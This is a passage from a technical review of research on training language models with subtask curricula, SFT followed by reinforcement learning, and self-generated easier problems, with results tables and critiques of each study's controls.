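Cheng and colleagues then used GRPO to train both kinds of model on combined questions. For this comparison, they trained the model that started with the combined task on some of those questions with SFT and kept the rest for RL. The arrows show scores before and after RL.

| Model and first stage | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
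| Qwen2.5-1.5B, components | 26.8 → 82.0 | 26.9 → 66.7 | 22.4 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, combined task | 71.9 → 79.3 | 60.2 → 67.4 | 26.1 → 33.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, components | 14.9 → 74.9 | 20.4 → 58.8 | 20.8 → 36.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, combined task | 51.3 → 83.8 | 41.0 → 71.5 | 10.5 → 17.1 |

Training on the components first clearly helped on new relations. Over three runs with Qwen, it averaged 48.8 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for training on the combined task throughout. It made no real difference on new sequences. With Llama, training on the components first lowered scores by 9 points on familiar sequences and 13 on new ones, so it would be the wrong choice for someone whose questions resemble the training data.

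Models needed training on both components, recall and reading, to generalise well. When Cheng and colleagues applied the same RL, on 12,800 combined questions, to models trained on only one component, neither generalised well. They also tried models that had trained on 10 or 20 percent of the combined questions. These started with about the same accuracy as the model trained on both components but gained almost nothing from RL, so a shortage of reward from low initial accuracy can't explain the difference.

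The main comparison is flawed because the components-first model always used the full set of component questions, while the model it was compared with sometimes had much less SFT data. Cheng and colleagues therefore set aside about 90,000 combined questions for RL and gave both models equal numbers of SFT examples, with the same mix of short and long questions. The components-first model still performed better at every training-set size, even with only about 18,000 examples.

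The components-first model evidently learned something from the 2,651 reading questions that it needed to benefit from RL. About 97 percent of the full set of component questions test recall, but extra practice at recalling facts doesn't seem to explain the result, because the recall-only model had that practice too and generalised poorly.

The success of RL also depended on how thoroughly the model had learned the components. RL worked poorly after 1,000 steps of component training and best after about 3,000, when the model had nearly stopped making errors on its training data. Another 1,000 steps made little difference.

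### Does the second stage have to be RL?

A further set of runs compares other ways of using the components. Here RL on the combined task means 12,800 questions.

| Training | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on components | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| SFT, then RL, on components | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| SFT on components, then RL on the combined task | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
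| SFT on components and the combined task, mixed | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

RL on the components alone barely improved performance on the combined task. After RL on combined questions, the model averaged 61.6 percent over the three levels, the same as after SFT on the full set of 180,919 combined questions.

Cheng and colleagues also tried SFT as the second stage, using the same 12,800 questions. It gave the best score on familiar sequences. On new relations, RL scored more than twice as high as SFT, so SFT scored roughly 25 percent or lower, hardly better than training on the components alone.

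The mixed run used no RL and no separate stages, yet it scored higher than the two-stage method on familiar and new sequences and came within 8 points of it on new relations. Adding the component questions to SFT on the combined task raised the score on new relations from 18.4 to 43.3 percent. Most of the benefit may therefore come from including the component questions rather than from teaching them first.

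Cheng and colleagues don't say how many combined questions the mixture contained, so there may have been many more than 12,800. They object that combined examples are often scarce in practice, which would make the mixture harder to put together.

### Functions inside functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a task whose components are exact operations on strings of letters. For example, one function removes the vowels, turning "petal" into "ptl". Another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end, turning "ptl" into "ptlltp". A third reduces repeated neighbouring letters to one, turning "ptlltp" into "ptltp". Level 1 problems apply one function, Level 2 problems apply one function to the result of another, and so on.

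There are 25 functions with meaningless names such as func_16, so the model can't guess what they do. Yuan and colleagues taught them to Llama 3.1 8B in two stages:

1. The model solved Level 1 problems with the function's definition in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept about 116,000 correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each function does. This form of SFT, which uses the model's own correct solutions, is called rejection fine-tuning.
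2. The model trained on further problems without definitions, using only some of the functions. The test problems combined the others, which the model knew individually but had never practised combining.

RL on single functions in the second stage raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90 percent, but Level 2 accuracy stayed below 25 percent and Levels 3 to 6 stayed near zero. RL on Level 2 problems raised Level 3 accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent and Level 4 accuracy from 1 to about 15 percent. Rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of Level 2 problems raised Level 3 accuracy by less than one point.

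RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. On Level 3 problems, the model without RL ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers, for instance by applying only one function. After RL on Level 2 problems, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar shift. Before RL, the components-first model usually made its first mistake early, when reading a fact from the prompt. After RL, it got about 72 percent of the way through the chain on average, and 70 percent of its first mistakes were failures of recall.

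Some of the string problems may be easier than their level suggests. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task with only 21 functions, after removing those that duplicate another or leave most inputs unchanged. One of the original functions deletes everything that isn't a letter, so it leaves "petal" unchanged, and a Level 3 problem that includes it may in effect have only two steps. Duplicates also make the test functions less separate from the training functions if one of a pair is used in training and the other in testing. Neither problem explains the gap between RL and rejection fine-tuning, since both models took the same test.

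Yuan and colleagues then tested for transfer to Countdown, the number puzzle from the E2H experiments. None of the models they tested had been trained with RL on Countdown.

| Training | Countdown with three numbers (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic Countdown and string skills | about 17 |
| The same, plus RL on single string functions | about 20 |
| The same, plus RL on single and paired string functions | 35 |

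A model trained on the string tasks but not on basic Countdown failed completely. Practice at combining string functions therefore seems to have taught a general skill of carrying out several steps, which helped only once the model knew the steps themselves. On Countdown problems with four numbers, the best model solved only about 6 percent.

### When the model knows the parts but can't combine them

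Several other experiments confirm that training a model on separate skills is often not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on individual mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69 percent, but the models usually failed on problems that needed two of them together.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of RL on data structures such as arrays and search trees. One model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other practised sequences, such as an insertion, a deletion and another insertion. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and improved or at least preserved performance on single operations. Training on single operations did little for sequences, especially those that switched between insertion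 and deletion. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but each sequence problem involves several operations, so the model trained on sequences probably also had more practice at single operations.

He and colleagues give a bound that shows why good components may not be enough. Let ε be the error rate on single operations, averaged over the situations in component training. For each situation, divide the expected number of times it comes up in a correct solution of the combined task by its share of the component training, and let C be the largest of these ratios. Then

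probability of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε.

For a task with T steps, C is at least T. If a model makes errors on 2 percent of single operations and the combined task has 20 steps, the upper bound on its failure rate can be no lower than 40 percent. If the combined task often reaches situations that are rare in component training, C is larger and the bound may guarantee nothing. The hardest tasks split into branches whose results the model must later merge. Training on single operations never includes a choice between branches, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee success on the combined task. When He and colleagues tested a task of this type, the model trained on single operations remained nearly perfect on them, but its accuracy on the combined task soon fell almost to zero as problems grew.

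There is at least one exception. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate moving objects. Each training problem involved a single skill, such as simulating a rotating box or gravity. After training, the model solved some problems that combined these skills, which it had almost never done before. It still failed on kinds of motion that required a different approach.

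In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report the result that conflicts most directly with Yuan and colleagues' findings. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B two kinds of arithmetic problem by SFT, then used RL on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. RL substantially improved accuracy on these chains if the SFT data had included chains of two, but otherwise produced no improvement, even though the model had learned both kinds of problem. They conclude that RL can strengthen an existing ability to combine skills but doesn't teach it from scratch, and describe this as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

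How hard the first problems were may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs of functions, which their model could often solve given many attempts. Cheng and colleagues' components-first model already answered 24 to 35 percent of the combined questions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of at least three, and a model that almost never completes a chain would earn almost no reward. They didn't try chains of two in the RL stage. Doing so would show whether the model needs worked examples of combining skills or just an easier place to start.

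Models trained with RL to combine two skills can often combine more than two. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4 percent after RL on these pairs, compared with 40.3 percent after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 percent. The effect therefore occurs with ordinary mathematics problems as well as invented string functions.

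The difficulty of a combination also depends on its structure. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the expressions that a model built for Countdown during RL. The model learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b × (c − d)). Both examples use the same number of operations, so counting component skills isn't enough to predict how hard a combination will be.

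### Does RL create skills or make them more likely?

These experiments also bear on a dispute about whether RL can build new abilities or only makes existing solutions more frequent. The main evidence for the second view is that the original model often catches up with the RL-trained model when both get many attempts at each problem.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns, depending on the first stage of training. The model without RL caught up after 32 attempts if it had started with the combined task, but was still clearly behind after 512 if it had started with the components. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the original model caught up on Levels 1 and 2, but on Level 5 the RL model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only amplification because they used tasks that the models could already do.

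In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could inspect the process more closely because they controlled all the pretraining data of a small transformer. The model learned to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time. During RL, it first became more reliable at single steps, then began merging several steps into one valid step. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Similarly, after RL on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL. But new strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised the single steps into procedures that RL could compress.

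Krishnamurthy and colleagues provide the best evidence for the opposing view. Their arithmetic problems can be solved forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each method suits one type of problem. When the SFT data included both methods, RL raised the model's accuracy from 47.0 to 95.7 percent, mainly because the model learned when to use each. A model trained only on the forward method improved from 57.0 to 58.3 percent under RL and never learned the backward method.

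Counting attempts can't fully settle the dispute. A model that finds a solution once in 10,000 tries on average has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it in 1,024 tries. If RL makes that solution common, one could call it a new skill or a greatly amplified old one. The two sides also define "new" differently. Yuan and colleagues count a new combination of known functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for a method absent from the earlier data. RL may well produce new combinations much more easily than new methods, and a subtask curriculum needs only new combinations.

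### How close is this to the T5 curriculum?

| | T5 crosswords | Cheng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Finding words from definitions, unscrambling letters | Recalling facts, reading facts | 25 string functions |
| Do they cover the target task? | Only partly | Yes | Yes |
| First phase | SFT | SFT | SFT on the model's own correct solutions |
| Second phase | SFT on clues | RL on combined questions | RL on paired functions |
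| Replay of components | Six or seven batches for every 20 of clues | None | None in one run, half of the problems in another |

The T5 training did not separate the component skills as cleanly as the table does, because one crossword drill combined two of them by giving T5 scrambled letters together with a definition. On real anagram clues, Rozner and colleagues measured 13.7 percent accuracy without a curriculum and 14.4 percent after practice with definitions. Adding practice with scrambled letters alone raised accuracy to 18.3 percent, and adding the combined drill raised it to 24.0 percent. Practice at a simple combination therefore helped more than separate practice. The two-part chains in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' SFT data played much the same role.

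Both T5 and Cheng and colleagues' model did best when the first phase ran until the model had nearly finished learning the components. The two experiments differed most in the second phase. T5 trained on clues by SFT, which was the weaker choice for new relations in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But their two-stage SFT run, unlike T5's, had no replay. Their mixed run, which included component questions throughout, handled new relations far better than two-stage SFT, so replay might have improved the two-stage version, though they did not test that. Replay seems less important under RL, since Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions whether or not the second phase included single functions.

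These results favour training a large language model for cryptic clues with SFT on the subtasks, then RL on the clues with a reward based on the final answer. The model would have to solve at least some clues before RL begins, which Gemma2-9B could do after SFT on hundreds of thousands of clues. When Cheng and colleagues' models had a similar start on the combined task, RL added only about 7 points on new relations, though with Llama it added more than 30 points on familiar and new sequences.

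## Where do easier tasks come from when nobody has written them?

The T5 crossword curriculum used hand-designed drills built from a large collection of American clues. Most hard problems have neither hand-designed drills nor a large collection of data to build them from.

Researchers have tried two ways of getting a language model to create easier tasks. The model either writes easier variants of a hard problem or splits a worked solution into smaller questions whose answers a program can check. Either kind of task can raise scores for reasons unrelated to being easier. The tasks add training data and may pass on knowledge from a stronger model, and a loose answer check may reward the wrong thing.

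### Easier variants of hard integrals

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, started with ten integrals that were beyond Llama 3.2 3B and turned them into about 5,000 easier ones:

1. A model lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator.
2. For each integral, the prompt suggests three to five of these changes at random and asks for ten variants at once.
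3. Each variant gets easier variants of its own, down to three levels.
4. Llama trains on the variants with GRPO. A program compares each answer with the integral numerically around five random points, so it needs no answer key.

On 100 other integrals, accuracy rose from 1 to 82 percent. With RL on the ten original integrals, accuracy never got above 3 percent and fell to zero within 30 updates.

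The starting score is so low partly because Simonds and Yoshiyama chose test problems that GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not. They also compare training on 5,000 problems with training on ten, so the effect of easier problems can't be separated from the effect of more problems. Training on a few thousand integrals as hard as the originals would have separated the two, but they report no such run. They credit the gain to the "carefully constructed difficulty gradient", and they may well be right, since the model almost never earned a reward on the originals.

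The gradient is rougher than that phrase suggests. One of their examples runs as follows:

∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx → ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx → ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx → ∫ 1/x² dx

The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the original integral simplifies to the third one, and the answer is arctan x. The second integral, supposedly the first easier version, is much harder than the original.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters and already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, practised on 9,000 variants of old questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam rose from 50 to 73 percent, averaged over three runs. Simonds and Yoshiyama do not report training this model on the old questions alone, so the gain could come from practice on integrals of any kind.

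They then trained the model separately for each exam question it still got wrong, using about 800 variants of that question and 100 updates. This raised the score to 90 percent, a gain of three to four questions. A question counted as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point in this process, which is a looser standard than allowing one attempt. However, the model solved fewer questions when it was given 100 attempts without the extra training. The extra training solved none of these questions when the model had not trained on the earlier 9,000 variants.

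### Variants during the contest

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used the same idea at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof first trained for weeks on millions of problems. During the contest, it kept training on its own variations of the contest problems until it found a full solution.

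AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Because Lean checks the proofs, AlphaProof's success is unlikely to come from a reward that accepts wrong ones. AlphaProof can also learn from disproving a false statement as well as from proving a true one. But Google DeepMind gives no score for the same system without the variations, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

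A second Lean system comes closer to providing the missing comparison. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a model that retrains between attempts at a theorem, using its earlier searches for proofs of the theorem and of smaller lemmas. The retrained model solved difficult problems that the original had missed with the same search budget, but the retraining took extra computing time.

### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

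In both of these systems, the hard problem itself is the starting point for the easier ones. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, took the hard problems away from the model that writes the questions. Their target was a set of MATH problems that Llama 3.2 3B had failed in all of 128 attempts. One copy of the model acts as a teacher and another as a student:

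1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. Its prompt names only broad topics, such as algebra and geometry.
2. Copies of the student train on each set for ten updates.
3. The teacher's reward for a set is the student's improvement on a sample of the hard problems.
4. The student normally goes back to its earlier weights. When the average reward passes a threshold, it keeps the improvement, and the questions behind it go into a collection.

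Sundaram and colleagues then trained a fresh student on the 128 to 256 collected questions and on the hard problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out hard MATH problems that each model solved.

| Training | 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Hard-only | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Hard-only, four times as many attempts per problem | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| Hard, plus questions from a teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty | 1.0 | 14.1 |
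| Hard, plus questions from a teacher rewarded for progress | 1.7 | 18.9 |
| Hard, plus 128 real MATH questions | 2.1 | 21.8 |

The teacher and student start as the same model, so the gain can't come from a stronger teacher. It can't come from the answer check either, because all the tests use real problems with known answers. The results vary a good deal between runs, and the 18.9 percent figure has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The same questions also helped on hard problems from OlympiadBench, which played no part in the teacher's training. The share solved within 32 attempts was 10.6 percent, compared with 6.9 percent after training only on hard problems.

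Finding the questions took 16 to 20 times as much compute as training a student on them. Each teacher needed 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, while a fresh student needed eight for about 12 hours. The control with extra attempts had only four times the usual compute, so it doesn't rule out that hard-only training would catch up if given equal compute. Training on 128 ordinary MATH questions worked at least as well and required no teacher, so the method makes sense only where no such questions exist.

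Independent evidence is limited so far. *CompassPlay* (2026) found no public code and rebuilt the method from its description, with five changes. It ran this version once, for 20 teacher updates instead of up to 200.

On MATH, Sundaram and colleagues trained the student on the generated questions first and the hard problems afterwards. On the other two datasets they mixed the two kinds, because in trials with real easier questions the staged version improved early and then crashed. *Question Begets Question* (2026) measured the effect of order on generated problems more directly. In each round, its method generates new problems from those the model solves often but not reliably. This raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 5.6 to 16.5 percent on the AIME papers of 2025 and 2026. Changing only the order of the rounds, with the same 6,000 problems and number of updates, made a difference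 of 2.0 points, less than a fifth of the total gain.

### Cutting a worked solution into questions

The second route needs a solution to each hard problem. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave such solutions to DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than the ones they trained. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned each solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, ending with the original problem. The model in training answers all four in one response, and a program checks each answer.

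The model earns reward only for correct answers before its first mistake. If rⱼ is 1 when answer j is correct and 0 when it isn't, the model's progress k is the largest number for which r₁ to rₖ are all 1. Every reward after position k becomes zero. An attempt with results (1, 1, 0, 1) has k = 2, so its rewards become (1, 1, 0, 0).

Under this rule, the attempt gets no credit for its correct answer to the fourth question, which is the original problem. Jiang and colleagues want to stop the model from earning rewards for later steps without getting the earlier steps they depend on right. In half of the attempts, the model sees only the original problem, and a correct final answer earns the usual reward. The rule would work badly for cryptic crossword clues, because solvers often guess the answer from the definition and work out the wordplay afterwards.

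GRPO then compares the attempts on each question separately. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), with one reward per question. No attempt gets credit for the original problem, so the model would learn nothing if only that problem were rewarded. On the second question, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first attempt's answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three have about −0.6.

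Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.4 percent on seven mathematics tests before training, 30.9 percent after GRPO on 1,024 hard problems, and 35.0 percent with the subproblems. The gain over GRPO was smaller for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 36.4 to 38.3 percent, and for Llama 3.2 3B, from 15.7 to 16.4 percent.

Jiang and colleagues ran unusually good controls on the 4-billion-weight model. These averages cover five of the tests.

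| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO on 1,024 hard problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2 |
| GRPO on the subproblems as 4,096 separate questions | 41.7 |
| Four questions together, reward for the last answer only | 43.9 |
| Four questions together, reward for every correct answer | 41.9 |
| Four questions together, reward for the unbroken run | 44.2 |
| The same, with questions written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 43.0 |

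Extra data accounts for little of the gain. Quadrupling the number of hard problems added 0.9 points, and mixing in the subproblems as separate questions added 1.4. A strong question writer helps but isn't essential, since a small model's questions still added 2.7 points. The question writer also had the reference solutions, so it didn't have to solve the problems itself.

The partial rewards contributed surprisingly little. Putting the four questions in one prompt and rewarding only the last answer already gave 3.6 of the 3.9 points. Rewarding every correct answer lowered the score, and the unbroken-run rule raised it to just above where it had been without partial rewards. That difference of 0.3 points is too small to show that partial rewards help. The main benefit seems to come from practising the steps together, in order, on the way to the hard answer. This fits the earlier finding that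 models need practice at combining skills and don't get it from separate drills.

Responses during training were also about one and a half times as long as under ordinary GRPO, so 300 updates took more compute. With 64 attempts per problem on the three hardest tests, the model trained with subproblems averaged 41.4 percent, only slightly above the untrained model's 40.5 percent, while GRPO lowered the average to 36.8 percent. The subproblems may have done more to preserve the model's range of solutions than to extend it.

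### Sending unsolved problems back to supervised fine-tuning

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Learn*, apply a similar idea to models so small that even a good worked solution is too hard to imitate. They divide the problems by how often the model solves them in 64 attempts, and give each group a different use:

- Problems that the model solves between 25 and 75 percent of the time come first in SFT.
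- Harder problems follow, with rewritten solutions. A stronger model scores each step for its importance and for how abruptly it follows from the last. The small model's own probabilities show how hard the step is to learn. The method then keeps, shortens, expands or drops the step, or turns it into a separate exercise in which the model writes that step from the ones before it.
- RL uses only problems that the model solves at least once.
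- For the rest, the stronger model finds the first mistake in a failed attempt, corrects it and writes a new solution. All of this becomes material for another round of SFT.

The separate exercises form a subtask curriculum that nobody had to design. He, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on GSM8K with two models, of about half a billion and one billion weights, comparing several SFT schedules with the same number of training tokens. Training on medium problems and then hard ones gave the best results over eight attempts, ahead of training on either group alone or on a mixture. This is one of the few equal-budget SFT results that favour an easier-first order, though it comes from very small models and grade-school problems.

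The full method also beat SFT, distillation and RL baselines on two models and five tests. The stronger model could explain the gain over RL on the original problems, because it supplies solutions that the small model couldn't find. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's solutions, controls for part of this, but not for the second round of help, which is aimed at the small model's own mistakes.

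### Tasks from exploration

Outside mathematics, there may be no worked solutions to split into easier tasks. AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated phone apps by writing code, took its creators five months of work to write. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) replaced such handwritten tasks with ones a model finds by exploring.

One copy of the model, the proposer, explores the environment, picks a task and carries it out. It marks subtasks as complete as it works, and the program saves the state of the environment each time. A second copy, the solver, then tries the same task from a description. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached at any point, so a failed attempt that completed two of three subtasks gets 0.67. The solver can complete subtasks in any order,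 so it still gets credit for a later subtask after failing an earlier one, which Jiang and colleagues' rule doesn't allow.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. ALFWorld tasks are household chores described in text, and ScienceWorld tasks are simple science experiments. The model tested on AppWorld has 30 billion weights, and the others have 4 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
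|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Generated tasks with subtask rewards | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Generated tasks, then human-written ones | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on the human-written tasks alone beat training on the generated ones, though by only 3 points on AppWorld. Combining the two did best everywhere, but it added 200 updates of self-play to the 150 on human-written tasks. Liu and colleagues don't report a longer run on the human-written tasks alone, so some of the combination's gain may come from extra training.

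The method used no stronger model, so a teacher can't explain the improvement. Nor can a faulty training reward, because the scores come from the benchmarks' own checks instead of the saved states. Without subtasks, the method scored 45.8 percent on AppWorld and 24.7 percent on ScienceWorld. Adding subtasks changes both the tasks the proposer writes and the rewards the solver gets, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

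On simple AppWorld tasks, training with subtasks worked about as well as training without them. Nearly all the advantage of using subtasks came on the most complex tasks, those that need the most code or the most calls to the apps. A model rewarded only for the final state should earn that reward least often on these tasks. By the end of training, 22 percent of attempts received no reward with subtask rewards, compared with 39 percent without them.

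### When the generated tasks are bad

Generated problems are often flawed. About 8 percent of the integrals written for Llama were effectively unsolvable, and many others were harder than the problems they were supposed to simplify. The model learns nothing under GRPO from problems it always fails, so these do little direct harm, but they waste the time spent generating and checking answers. A flawed question does more damage in Jiang and colleagues' chains. If the second question is ambiguous or has the wrong reference answer, correct answers to the third and fourth earn no reward. This is more likely in longer chains, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues stopped at four questions.

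Generated questions can help a student even when many of their answers are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sundaram and colleagues used as a judge, rated the answers fully correct for only 32.8 percent of the questions that helped the student, and rated 63 percent of the questions well posed. The teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty gave correct answers more often, at 55 percent, but its questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer. However, the moderate-difficulty teacher's questions were also much less varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. Training again on the same questions with corrected answers would isolate it. In RL, a wrong answer may do little damage because the student seldom produces the same wrong answer and so is seldom rewarded for it. SFT wouldn't offer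 this protection, because it trains the student to reproduce the answers it is given.

Generated tasks can also be too close to existing problems, or too easy, to be useful. When Simonds and Yoshiyama simply asked their model for easier versions, it kept producing near-copies. Third-level variants of the competition integrals were trivial. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), which builds new problems from parts of old ones, reports that without a difficulty limit its teacher tends to produce easy paraphrases. Sundaram and colleagues left sample questions out of the teacher's prompt partly because the teacher often copied them.

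One remedy is to tie the generator to the target. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives its generator a specific hard problem so that the new problems will be relevant to it. But closeness to the target is, by itself, a poor predictor of which questions will help, as the T5 drills showed. On hard problems from HARP, another competition collection, training on hard problems alone led to 8.2 percent being solved in 32 attempts. Adding 128 ordinary HARP questions raised this only to 8.7 percent, while adding 128 MATH questions raised it to 11.9 percent and adding the self-taught teacher's questions raised it to 12.3 percent.

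Simplifying a problem can also remove what made it hard. Llama still struggled with integrals that need several techniques at once, even after training on thousands of easier ones. An easier variant often needs only one technique, so it gives no practice at combining several.
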